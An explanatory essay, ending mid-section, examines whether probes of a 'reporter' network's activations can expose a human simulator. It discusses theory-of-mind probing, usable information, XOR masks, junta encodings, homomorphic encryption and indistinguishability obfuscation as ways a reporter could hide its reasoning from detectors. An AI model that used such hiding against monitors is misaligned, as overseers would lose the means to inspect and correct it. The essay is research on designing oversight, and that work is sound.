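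Language models seem to represent what other people believe separately from what is true. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in half of the versions. The researchers trained two linear probes on each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), one to tell whether Noor would believe the statement and one to tell whether it was true.

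Many heads carried the all-knowing view. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting Noor's view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. These probes could not have used the truth to predict Noor's beliefs, because the stories paired each belief equally often with each state of the world. Δ is 0 in that design, compared with 0.9 in the vault example. Developers of a vault could not easily copy the design, since they would need as many conflict questions as ordinary ones and would have to recognise which were which. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) ran similar probes on a model that takes video as input and found the main character's beliefs in many heads, from the middle layers to the last.

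Zhu and colleagues also show that a model can represent a belief but make little use of it. Mistral answered only 33% of questions about false beliefs correctly, even though some of its attention heads represented the character's belief. When the researchers shifted its activations in the direction that marks a statement as true for the character but false in reality, its false-belief score rose to 66%, while its true-belief score fell from 95% to 85%. A shift in a random direction left the false-belief score at 33%.

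A detector trained on such representations could pick up any mismatch with the current state of the world, not just a false belief. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found, mainly in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, middle-layer attention heads that track whether any representation differs from the world's current state. The same heads respond to an outdated photograph, which involves no one's beliefs. Separate heads in later layers retrieve the answer. The researchers leave open whether the model also has computations specific to beliefs.

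This would be a problem for McCarter's scheme. In the vault, the faked footage is itself a representation that differs from the world, and an honest reporter has to detect the difference, while a copier never compares the footage with anything. If the detector learned to treat signs of such a mismatch as signs of human belief, it would penalise the honest reporter and pass the copier.

Other people's views may also influence a model's own. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truth probe to a model's first answer in a conversation, then tracked the frozen probe's output after the user replied. The output moved with whichever answer the model kept. The paper also cites work in which one model's assertion shifted another model's internal representation of whether a statement was true. A viewer who confidently tells the reporter that the diamond is safe might therefore change a truth probe's output.

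Knowing which belief controls the answer may be more informative than knowing which beliefs are present. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) studied this with sentences in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really another colour. It concludes that, in several open models, believed and real values share the same internal slot, and the model separates them by how it routes them. A detector that reads only the slot might find "blue" without being able to tell whether that is the cup's real colour or only what Anna believes.

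Developers could test directly whether the viewer's belief controls the reporter's answer by altering the reporter's representation of that belief and asking again whether the diamond is there. This should change a human simulator's answer but not an honest reporter's, even if the honest reporter represents the viewer's belief in detail. The test would therefore remove the false alarm over the reporter that explains itself well. The copier is harder to test because it has only one variable, and altering it changes the copier's answer just as altering an honest reporter's representation of the truth would change its answer. To interpret the result, developers would already have to know whether that variable represents the diamond or the picture of it.

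## What a detector can read from activations

McCarter's scheme works only if a simulation leaves suitable state in the reporter's activations (premise 2) and the detector can read that state (premise 3). These premises are easy to confuse because people say that activations "contain" information both when a simple probe can find it and when finding it would take longer than the age of the universe, in which case it is present but not readable.

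### Information that is present

Mutual information measures what is present. For a property Y and activations R it is

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R and has unlimited computing power. The bits in the vault examples so far were bits of mutual information.

Under the *data processing inequality*, computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. Each layer of a network computes its activations from those of the layer before, so mutual information with the viewer's belief is highest at the input and can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer.

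*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) draws an awkward conclusion from this about probes of BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. Different sentences almost certainly produce different numbers, so one could in principle recover the sentence from them. The numbers therefore contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example. If we assign every sentence its own whole number, that number has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's representation, although it is far less useful.

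Under this measure, premise 2 holds for any reporter whose activations preserve the footage, honest or not. To tell honest reporters from human simulators, we need a measure that accounts for what the detector can compute.

### Information that a detector can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed such a measure. First choose a class V of predictors, for example all linear probes. Each predictor f in the class takes the activations and gives a probability for each value of Y. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct value, which is 0 bits for a certain and correct prediction, 1 bit for a probability of 50%, and much more for a confident mistake. Then

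H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | R) that any f in V can reach

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty a probe in V can achieve without access to R. If Y is "yes" half the time and the best probe in V always assigns 90% probability to the correct value, the penalty falls from 1 bit to 0.15 bits, so the activations provide 0.85 bits of usable information. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

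Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they contain almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting them adds no mutual information but adds much usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for usable information.

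The Alignment Research Center made a similar point about contest entries that train a second AI to infer the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. If the reporter uses those activations as a random seed, inferring them may be possible in principle but take far too much computation.

### One bit stored in two numbers

Suppose the reporter has computed whether the viewer believes the diamond is there. Let b be 1 if the viewer does and 0 if not, with both values equally common. The reporter stores a random bit r and the *exclusive-or* of b and r, rather than storing b in a single activation. The exclusive-or, c, is 1 if b and r differ and 0 if they are the same.

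| b | r | c | g₁ = r + c | g₂ = max(0, r + c − 1) | g₁ − 2g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A detector that reads only r or only c gets no information about b, because r is random and c is 1 half the time whatever b is. But r and c together determine b, so their mutual information with b is 1 bit.

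A linear probe on both numbers computes a score s = w₁r + w₂c + v and converts it to a probability. In the two rows where b is 0, the scores are v and w₁ + w₂ + v. In the two rows where b is 1, they are w₂ + v and w₁ + v. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the average score is the same for either value of b, whatever the weights. The probe therefore does best by giving a probability of 50% every time. Its loss is then 1 bit, the same as from guessing, so the usable information is 0.

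Even here, the result depends on which predictors the class includes. A rule that outputs "yes" whenever r + c is above 0.5 is right in three of the four rows, which gives it an inference advantage of 0.5. *The XOR Problem*, a university course text, proves that no rule of this kind gets all four right. A small nonlinear probe gets all four right because g₁ − 2g₂ in the table always equals b, and it needs only one operation that a linear probe lacks.

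The reporter doesn't need real randomness to do this. It could compute r from some detail of the predictor's state using a pseudorandom generator, a fixed calculation that stretches a short seed into a long string of bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) proved that for an observer with limited computing time, a secure generator's output is almost as unpredictable as random bits, even though the seed determines all of it.

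### Why a later layer can be easier to read

Suppose the reporter's next layer computes g₁ and g₂. A linear probe on that layer can recover b. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers, but the information usable by a linear probe rises from 0 to 1 bit. Much of the purpose of a network's layers is to make information easier to use.

Probes on real models show a similar rise. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from a set of premises. They trained linear probes on the activations and measured AUC, the chance that a probe would score a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The probes' AUC was between 0.50 and 0.60 up to layer 4 and had risen to 0.95 to 0.96 by layer 16.

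Part of this rise comes from the model moving information between positions in the text. The probes read activations at a single position, which before the first layer holds information only about its own word. But this can't explain the whole rise, because a classifier that used a general-purpose encoding of the text reached only 0.64, and a measure of how many words the conclusion shared with the premises reached 0.76. The model had also done some of the logical work that made the verdict readable.

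The steps of a simulation may be readable only between the layer that computes them and the layer that discards them, so a detector should read many layers. A reporter might also never combine r and c. To store "not b", for instance, it only has to flip c, and some cryptographic methods carry out whole computations without combining the values.

### What a probe's success shows

A probe that works on new examples shows that people can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction well established. For example, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that early in the training of the language model Pythia-6.9B, a probe could classify a sentence's subject as singular or plural from the model's activations before the model's predictions reflected the difference.

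The information a probe reads may come from the text itself rather than from anything the model has worked out. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined earlier probes that read whether a statement is true. For statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, a classifier with no access to the model reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 using only short runs of characters and words. A probe's success on those statements is therefore weak evidence that it reads something the model worked out. Success on a different kind of statement is much stronger evidence. When Garg trained the text classifier on the number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it did no better than chance, but the probes still reached 0.97.

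For McCarter's detector, the text corresponds to the footage. If a powerful detector infers a viewer's belief from the footage, it does so through its own reasoning, not the reporter's.

### What activations add to the answer

One way to deal with this is to measure only what the activations add to something the detector already has. *Conditional probing*, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, trains one probe on a baseline B alone and another on B together with the activations. The difference estimates

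I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

Training one probe on the baseline and another on the activations, then subtracting their scores, can undervalue the activations. Activations that record only what the baseline lacks could score below the baseline, even though they add information. Hewitt and colleagues found a mild case of this in ELMo, an older language model. With simple subtraction, its first layer seemed to add 0.20 bits about words' parts of speech and its second layer 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent gap between the layers arose because the second layer had lost information that the word alone already provides.

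In the vault, the reporter's answer is a natural baseline. In the earlier example with three checks, the answer alone gave 0.54 bits about the viewer's checks. A detector able to read everything in the activations would gain another 2.46 bits from the full simulator, 1.27 from the shortcut reporter, and nothing from the copier or from an honest reporter that represents only the truth. A full simulator therefore stands out much more clearly, although an honest reporter that represents shadows and clocks for other purposes could still cause a false alarm.

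However, the detector has to look for the viewer's reasoning and not just their conclusion. A human simulator's answer is already the viewer's conclusion, so its activations can't add any information about that conclusion. In the earlier example with 2,000 questions, an honest answer leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the viewer's conclusion. If an honest reporter represents that conclusion in order to explain itself, its activations would add those 0.29 bits. A penalty on the information that activations add to the answer about the viewer's conclusion would therefore penalize the honest reporter but not the human simulator.

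The choice of baseline can also greatly change how much hidden knowledge a probe seems to find. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 of the logic questions, so a probe that reached 0.964 seems to find a lot when compared with those answers. But Villuri and colleagues found that the difference between the scores the model computes for "yes" and "no" before it answers reached 0.887 without any probe. The probe added only 0.076 to that, and 0.008 in a model with 8 billion parameters. Most of the knowledge was already in the output scores, but the model still answered "yes" every time because the difference was always on the "yes" side of the threshold.

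Other studies have also found small gains from activations. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tried to predict when models would make mistakes about computer security. Their baseline combined everything available without looking inside the model, including the question, the answer, the output scores and repeated samples. Adding activations raised the AUC by about 0.004 when models had to recall identifiers and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations predicted whether an answer was correct at most 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did.

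This is less discouraging for McCarter than it looks. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that a model's activations must encode its decision to refuse somewhere, because the model itself makes that decision, whereas the model need not represent whether an answer is correct, because that depends on the world. The steps of a simulation are more like the decision to refuse, because the reporter has to carry them out.

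A small gain may also mean that there was little to find. Garg trained a transformer to combine the results of several studies and tested it on noisier studies. The gain from its activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31 (as a share of the variation in the target), while the most that any probe could have gained fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations still provided about 95% of what was available, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the model was doing worse. In the vault, if each of the viewer's checks passes 99% of the time instead of half the time, a full simulator's activations can add at most 0.05 bits to its answer, down from 2.46. Developers who tested only on such ordinary footage could easily miss a full simulator.

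### What a probe's failure shows

A probe's failure shows only that this class of probe, with this training data, did not find the information. Garg's results for a model trained to play the board game Othello show how such a failure can wrongly suggest that the model did not keep track of the board. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty had an accuracy of 0.74, lower than the 0.80 that a classifier reached from a record of who placed each disc, without working out which discs had since changed colour.

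But a linear probe reached 0.99 when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, so the first probe had the same difficulty as a linear probe on r and c. The model represented the board in a simple form, but the researchers had started with the wrong labels. McCarter's detector could fail in the same way if the reporter encodes a viewer's beliefs relative to something the belief model leaves out.

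Too little data can also make a probe fail. By the data processing inequality, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as the word alone. Yet in several languages, including Basque and Turkish, Pimentel and colleagues extracted less of this information from BERT than from a fixed list of numbers for each word. They attribute this to limited training data. Xu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error that limited data causes. For linear probes, halving that limit takes four times as much data. The limit is looser for more flexible probes.

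McCarter's detector has an advantage over most probes because developers can produce more training examples for it just by running the networks on more inputs.

Other methods sometimes detect a connection that probes miss. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used two-layer neural networks to predict a language model's later activations from its earlier ones, to see how far ahead it plans. The results were inconclusive, but an analysis of compressed summaries of the activations measured a statistical dependence between the earlier and later ones. Developers could use such a measurement to decide which activations to examine, though they could not learn from it what the reporter was computing.

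### A detector built like the reporter

A linear probe may be too weak to find information that the reporter uses, while a detector with unlimited computing power can find a viewer's belief even in an honest reporter's activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, argue that a probe should have the same architecture as the part of the model that reads the activations, so that the probe's success shows how much information that part could extract.

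They tested this by training a new attention head, as a probe, to recover a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT's activations. It extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about that structure. A more restricted probe extracted only 23, so it would have underestimated what an attention head can extract. But none of BERT's own attention heads closely matched the grammatical structure. BERT could use nearly all of this information, but whether it does is still unknown.

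In the exclusive-or example, a probe with the same architecture as the reporter's next layer would find b if that layer can compute g₁ and g₂. But the reporter may not use b until ten layers later, after several more steps of unscrambling, and a one-layer probe could then be too weak. A safer detector would have the architecture of all the remaining layers. For activations near the input, it would be almost as large as the reporter.

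It is unclear whether simple probes will become less adequate as models grow. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) used linear probes to predict whether a model knew the answer to a question. The best AUC was 0.953 for a model with 8 billion parameters but 0.890 for one with 31 billion. The models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, probe performance rose with model size, from 0.964 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.989 at 8 billion.

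### What "hidden from a detector" has to specify

A claim that a reporter hides its simulation means little without a description of the detector. A testable version would be that no two-layer probe trained on a million examples can read the viewer's checks from layers 10 to 20. This version specifies the class of detector, its training data and the layers it reads, each of which can change the result.

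If r and c are at different layers or word positions, a detector that reads only r or only c gets no information about b, even with unlimited computing power. The reporter can still combine them if its later layers have access to both. Many probes read one position at a time, so they would miss b if r and c were at different positions.

The claim should also specify how much computation goes into training and running the detector. Suppose the reporter stores b as the exclusive-or of 30 activations among 1,000, each 0 or 1 and random on its own. Any 29 of the 30 carry no information about b, so a detector that improves by small steps gets no sign that it is close. There are more than 10⁵⁷ possible groups of 30. A detector designed to look for exclusive-ors could find the right group quickly by solving a set of equations, but an ordinary neural network might never find it, even if it is large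 enough to compute b.

Finally, the claim should specify whether the detector has the reporter's weights. McCarter's detector reads only activations. With the weights, developers could trace which activations the next layer combines to find r and c without trying every pair. They could also initialize the detector as a copy of the reporter's remaining layers, which already do any unscrambling the reporter does.

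## Computation that stays unreadable while it runs

A reporter that can hide one belief in an exclusive-or of thirty activations might be able to hide a whole simulation in a similar way. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample to McCarter's family of proposals, the *deliberately obfuscated human simulator*, relies on this possibility. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that its outputs stay the same but nobody can read how it works.

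### The obfuscated human simulator

The counterexample is a chain of five claims.

1. For any reporter, there is a more complicated version that gives the same answers but that developers cannot easily adapt to other tasks.
2. Some such version of the human simulator does badly on whatever human-prediction tests the developers add to training.
3. If human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation, the obfuscated simulator is still simpler and faster than the translator.
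4. Having the obfuscated simulator does not help developers build a good predictor of people, because undoing the obfuscation can be harder than training such a predictor from scratch.
5. The added tests therefore cannot show whether training produced an obfuscated human simulator or a direct translator.

Whether an obfuscated simulator runs faster than an honest translator depends on how much faster simulation is before obfuscation. Suppose simulation takes a million operations per answer, honest translation takes a billion, and obfuscation multiplies a program's running time by k. The obfuscated simulator is then faster only if k is below 1,000. Under the contest's rules, the breaker can make the ratio between translation and simulation time large enough to exceed k, but in a real system that ratio is fixed.

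The claim about the added tests has an exception, because a human simulator's answer always reveals the viewer's belief. Obfuscation can hide only the steps that lead to that belief, such as the result of each check on the footage, and extra facts, such as how confident the viewer would be.

ARC used the same counterexample against two entries that extended a penalty from Christiano and colleagues. The original penalty applies to reporters that work with many predictors, so a human simulator escapes it by checking a detail of its predictor before it answers. The two entries would also penalise any reporter that developers could easily change to work with many predictors, for example by deleting the check. If the reporter obfuscates the check together with the simulation, deleting the check could be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch.

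### Computing on encrypted data

Two cryptographic tools show how far such hiding can go. One is *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer work on data it cannot read. Given an encrypted value x, the computer can produce an encrypted f(x), for any function f it can compute, without decrypting anything. The scheme guarantees that whoever holds the secret key can decrypt the result to get f(x), and that an observer without the key cannot feasibly tell encryptions of different values apart.

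A reporter could encrypt the footage as it arrives, run the viewer's inference on the encrypted footage, and decrypt only the verdict. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) calls a similar pattern in earlier work on obfuscation "encrypt-evaluate-decrypt".

| Stage of the run | What the activations contain | What a detector without the key can read |
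|---|---|---|
| Footage arrives | Plain footage | The footage, but no reasoning about it |
| Simulation | Encrypted results of the viewer's checks | Nothing about the checks |
| Decryption | The encrypted verdict turning into a plain one | The verdict, and possibly the key |
| Answer | The plain verdict | The verdict |

The reporter has to decrypt the verdict before it can answer, so the verdict becomes readable late in the run, but the checks can stay encrypted throughout. In the earlier example with three checks, a full simulator left 3 bits of information about them and a copier left 0.54. An encrypted full simulator that decrypts only its verdict would look like the copier to a detector, even though it carries out every check. Measuring mutual information would not help the detector tell them apart, because mutual information includes what could be recovered with unlimited computing power,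 while the usable information about the encrypted checks is close to zero.

The key is the weak point because this reporter has to both hold it and do the computation. Normally the owner of the data keeps the key and a different computer does the work. Here the key would be in the reporter's weights, where developers could look for it, and decryption would also leave traces in the activations. For example, many schemes hide data in equations that contain small random errors, and to decrypt, the reporter computes a value that exposes the error. A detector that read enough of these values could remove the errors, solve the equations for the key, and then decrypt the viewer's checks. The guarantee applies only to observers who see the encrypted data but not the decryption process, so it does not cover this detector.

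### Hiding the program itself

A reporter would need to hide its program as well as its data to avoid exposing a key. *Obfuscation* (2026), an introduction to techniques for hiding programs, describes an obfuscated program as one that anyone can run on ordinary inputs to get ordinary outputs, while its internal workings stay hidden. Ideally, having the program would reveal no more than putting inputs into a sealed box and reading the outputs. In 2001, researchers proved that no method can achieve this for every program, because someone who has a program's code can do things that someone with a sealed box cannot, such as feed the program its own code.

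Cryptographers settled for a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. The definition in *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) has two parts. The obfuscated program must give the same output as the original on every input. And if two programs C₀ and C₁ have the same size and the same outputs, then for any attacker with a feasible amount of computing power,

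| P(attacker says "yes" given obfuscated C₀) − P(attacker says "yes" given obfuscated C₁) |

must be negligible. This has the same form as the inference advantage of a detector, with the choice of program as the hidden property.

The definition also covers a program while it runs. Anyone who has the obfuscated program can run it and record every intermediate value, so a detector that reads activations is one of the attackers the definition allows for. If such a detector could tell which of the two programs was running, the obfuscation would have failed. A simulation is therefore no harder to hide during a run if the reporter is obfuscated in this way, contrary to what McCarter expects.

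Indistinguishability obfuscation hides only what differs between programs with the same outputs. If a full simulator and a copier agree on every input, and the shorter program is padded until both are the same size, no feasible detector can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The obfuscated simulator therefore reveals no more about the viewer's checks than the obfuscated copier does. Developers can still learn anything that follows from the outputs. For example, if the reporter also answers the question "Does the clock jump?", they can learn the result of that check by asking. ARC allowed for this when it described an obfuscated reporter as useless for other tasks except as a black box, a program that people run without looking inside.

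The definition does not guarantee that an obfuscated human simulator will look like an obfuscated direct translator, because it covers only programs that give the same answer on every input, and these two differ on conflict questions. It also does not guarantee that the obfuscation itself will be hidden. Developers who could read most of an honest reporter might grow suspicious of a reporter with a large block that no tool could interpret. McCarter's penalty would not increase for such a block, since it counts only readable traces of human belief.

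### What the hiding costs

Known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are extremely slow. According to *Obfuscation*, the methods with the best security proofs take more than λ¹⁰ steps, where λ is the security parameter, roughly the logarithm of the time an attack would take. Cryptographers usually set λ to 100 or 120, which means more than 10²⁰ or 6 × 10²⁰ steps, respectively. The methods are slow because they nest schemes similar to homomorphic encryption several layers deep and repeat the work for each bit of the input.

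A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 28 hours for 10²⁰ steps. An obfuscated simulator would be faster than a direct translator only if the translator took longer than that to produce a single answer. Developers could not use a translator that slow, so they would have no honest reporter to choose over the simulator. On today's figures, a simulator hidden by indistinguishability obfuscation would therefore not be faster than the translator in any system that people could run.

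Obfuscated programs might come to need less computation. *Obfuscation* compares the field to SNARKs in 2010. SNARKs are short proofs that a computer has run a computation correctly, and they became far more efficient once people knew they were possible. In the paper's hopeful scenario, an obfuscated program takes a day to run on a powerful graphics chip. That would be fast enough for uses like a private election, but too slow for a reporter that developers want to train on millions of questions.

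Homomorphic encryption is much further along than indistinguishability obfuscation. Microsoft has used it to check whether people's passwords have leaked, and banks have used it to compute on sensitive records. How much it slows a computation depends heavily on the computation, so no single value of k fits the comparison above. The claim about computational overhead is more plausible here than for obfuscation, but homomorphic encryption achieves the lower overhead by exposing the reporter's key.

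### Whether training would find it

ARC's argument is about which reporter would get the best score, but training changes weights a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the loss, rather than searching through all possible reporters. It can therefore reach an obfuscated simulator only if the steps along the way also lower the loss.

For the simplest kind of hiding, such a path exists. Write the viewer's belief b and a random bit r as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, so that multiplying them does the work of the exclusive-or. Suppose the reporter stores a plain copy of the belief, u·b, and a masked copy, v·b·r. To answer, it adds the plain copy to d times the masked copy multiplied by r. Since r·r is always 1, the result is

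y = (u + d·v) · b

A linear probe can find the plain copy but not the masked one, so the penalty pushes u towards 0, while the answer term pushes u + d·v towards 1. If d and v both start at 0.1, the masked copy contributes only 0.01 at first. As u shrinks, the answer term increases d and v until the masked copy has replaced the plain one. The answers can stay correct the whole time. If d and v both start at exactly 0, neither ever changes, because the slope for each is proportional to the other.

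Elaborate hiding is much harder for training to reach in one go. Suppose the mask combines thirty random bits and the reporter needs a separate weight to remove each one. The masked copy's contribution is then proportional to the product of all thirty weights. If each weight starts at 0.1, the slope for any one of them is proportional to the product of the other twenty-nine, which is 10⁻²⁹ and so too small to ever affect training. Real encryption is even harder to reach, since a partly correct key usually decrypts to nonsense and a half-built scheme doesn't improve the answers.

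However, training against a detector could produce masks of many bits that the reporter would never have learned in one step, by adding the bits one at a time. Once a one-bit mask is in place, a stronger detector may learn to undo it, and the reporter then benefits from adding a second bit. Each addition starts from a working mask and needs only a few new weights, so the gradient toward it is not tiny. It is much less clear that this process would lead to anything as intricate as homomorphic encryption, and indistinguishability obfuscation seems out of reach.

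A person could build such a network on purpose, as cryptographers do in their theorems about backdoors. But McCarter's scheme only has to handle reporters that training produces, so the ease of building such a network by hand is weak evidence about the danger.

### Simpler hiding may be enough

ARC partly anticipated these objections. It called indistinguishability obfuscation "an extreme illustration" and added that simpler forms of obfuscation would defeat each concrete proposal in the family. This reply is strong because the reporter only has to defeat the detector it faces.

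A full simulator can mask each of the viewer's three checks with its own random bit. A linear detector then gets no usable information about any of them, and the reporter needs only a few extra operations per check. Masking can also defeat a test of how far developers must adjust a reporter before it predicts people well, if the test allows only small changes to the final layer and that layer receives only masked values. The reporter might defeat a search for structural similarities by running the checks in an unusual order or merging two of them into one step. None of these tricks requires cryptography, and each multiplies the computation needed for the simulation by a small number.

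A small nonlinear detector can undo a one-bit mask. A detector can undo a thirty-bit mask by solving equations, because each run of the reporter gives one exact equation about which of the 1,000 activations belong to the group. The reporter can make this much harder by letting some of the equations be wrong. The detector needs 1,000 correct equations to solve for 1,000 unknowns, and if 3.2% of the equations are wrong, the chance that 1,000 random ones are all correct is about 1 in 10¹⁴. The errors would also make the reporter occasionally misread its own mask, but it could store several masked copies and take a majority vote.

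Cryptographers build on problems of this kind, such as *learning with errors* (LWE), in which every equation contains a small error and the arithmetic wraps around at some number q, as hours do on a clock. For example, if q is 17 and the secret numbers are x = 3 and y = 5, then 2x + 4y is 26, which wraps around to 9, but with the error added an attacker might see 10. With only two secret numbers, an attacker who has a few such equations can easily solve them by trying every x and y. With hundreds, nobody knows a feasible method. The standard assumption is that attackers cannot even tell the equations from random numbers.

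*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) shows that a reporter might need very little to exploit this. A *junta* is a rule that depends on only a few of its inputs. If the reporter stores a belief as a function of ten activations among 1,000, it can look up the belief in a table of 1,024 entries, but a detector that does not know which ten matter has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups to consider. The paper proves that, if LWE is hard enough, no efficient method can learn all such rules from examples once the number of relevant inputs grows slightly faster than log log N, where N is the total number of inputs. This applies to detectors of any kind and size that can be trained and run in a feasible amount of time, even if they only have to do slightly better than chance.

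McCarter considers this a more serious problem than indistinguishability obfuscation because it takes the reporter little computation. But the theorem shows only that hard cases exist among all possible rules and all possible patterns of activations, and the reporter would have to produce one of the hard patterns. The theorem describes what happens as N grows without bound, so it gives no figure for a network with 1,000 activations. It also applies only to detectors that learn solely from examples, whereas developers with the weights could see which ten activations the next layer looks up.

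### The assumptions as of December 2026

All these guarantees assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and nobody has proved that any of them is. Such assumptions have suffered setbacks in 2026.

Jain, Lin and Sahai showed, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, how to build indistinguishability obfuscation for all programs of feasible size from four assumptions.

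| Assumption | What an attacker must be unable to do |
|---|---|
| Learning with errors | Tell equations with a small error in each from random numbers |
| Learning parity with noise | Tell equations from random numbers when only a small share of them are wrong |
| A simple pseudorandom generator | Tell its output from random bits, although each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed |
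| Decision linear | Tell whether one hidden exponent is the sum of two others, in a type of algebraic group |

Each problem must be *subexponentially* hard, which roughly means that an attack on a problem of size k must take at least 2 to the power kᶜ steps for some fixed c above 0, which may be small. This method was a large advance because earlier ones relied on newly invented assumptions or had no proof. Homomorphic encryption assumes less, and Vardi lists it among the tools that standard assumptions about LWE support.

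A large quantum computer would break the decision linear assumption because it could compute the hidden exponents, a task called the *discrete logarithm problem*. Cook notes in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (2026) that cryptography relying on this problem will fail once such a machine exists. Branco and colleagues call the existence of quantum-safe obfuscation the main pressing question in the area. The current candidates use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which also underlie LWE. They all rely on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken. Branco and colleagues proved that quantum-safe obfuscation of all programs would follow from a quantum-safe, subexponentially hard form of LWE together with a method that obfuscates only *pseudorandom functions*, whose outputs look random. Nobody has yet shown from standard assumptions that such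 a method exists.

Quantum attacks make no difference to a detector that runs on ordinary chips, but they would matter if developers recorded a reporter's activations now and analyzed them later with a quantum computer.

#### Anthropic's lattice result

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with AI, that attacks some problems on *structured* lattices far faster than any earlier method. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that these lattices have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient, and that generic lattices lack these properties. Until now, the best practical attacks have ignored this structure, in effect treating both kinds of lattice as equally hard.

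Cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) examined the result before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as n to the power O(log n), where n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks is fixed. This is *quasi-polynomial*, far below subexponential. The attack covers some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the structured relatives of LWE. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) concludes that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers, while generic LWE apparently remains unbroken.

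The formula is a poor guide to real systems because it leaves out constants, and the computation required also grows with the number of blocks. The current standards use n = 256, for which n to the power log₂ n is only 2⁶⁴, but CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest version of the standards. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the result has no practical consequences for today's security systems, though it has lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices.

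Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. CIRG added that some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Goldwasser (2026), who has a financial interest as co-founder of a company that sells homomorphic encryption, agreed with CIRG in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack does not weaken systems based on unstructured lattices. Homomorphic encryption built on unstructured LWE is therefore unaffected. Many practical schemes use Ring-LWE, a structured variant, for speed, but CIRG estimated the resources needed to attack encryption and signature standards, not those schemes.

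Goldwasser also says AI companies have privately told the authorities about other discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use, so the public evidence may be incomplete.

#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month earlier, OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic then published its own refutation. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis held that, for some fixed c above 0, every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables.

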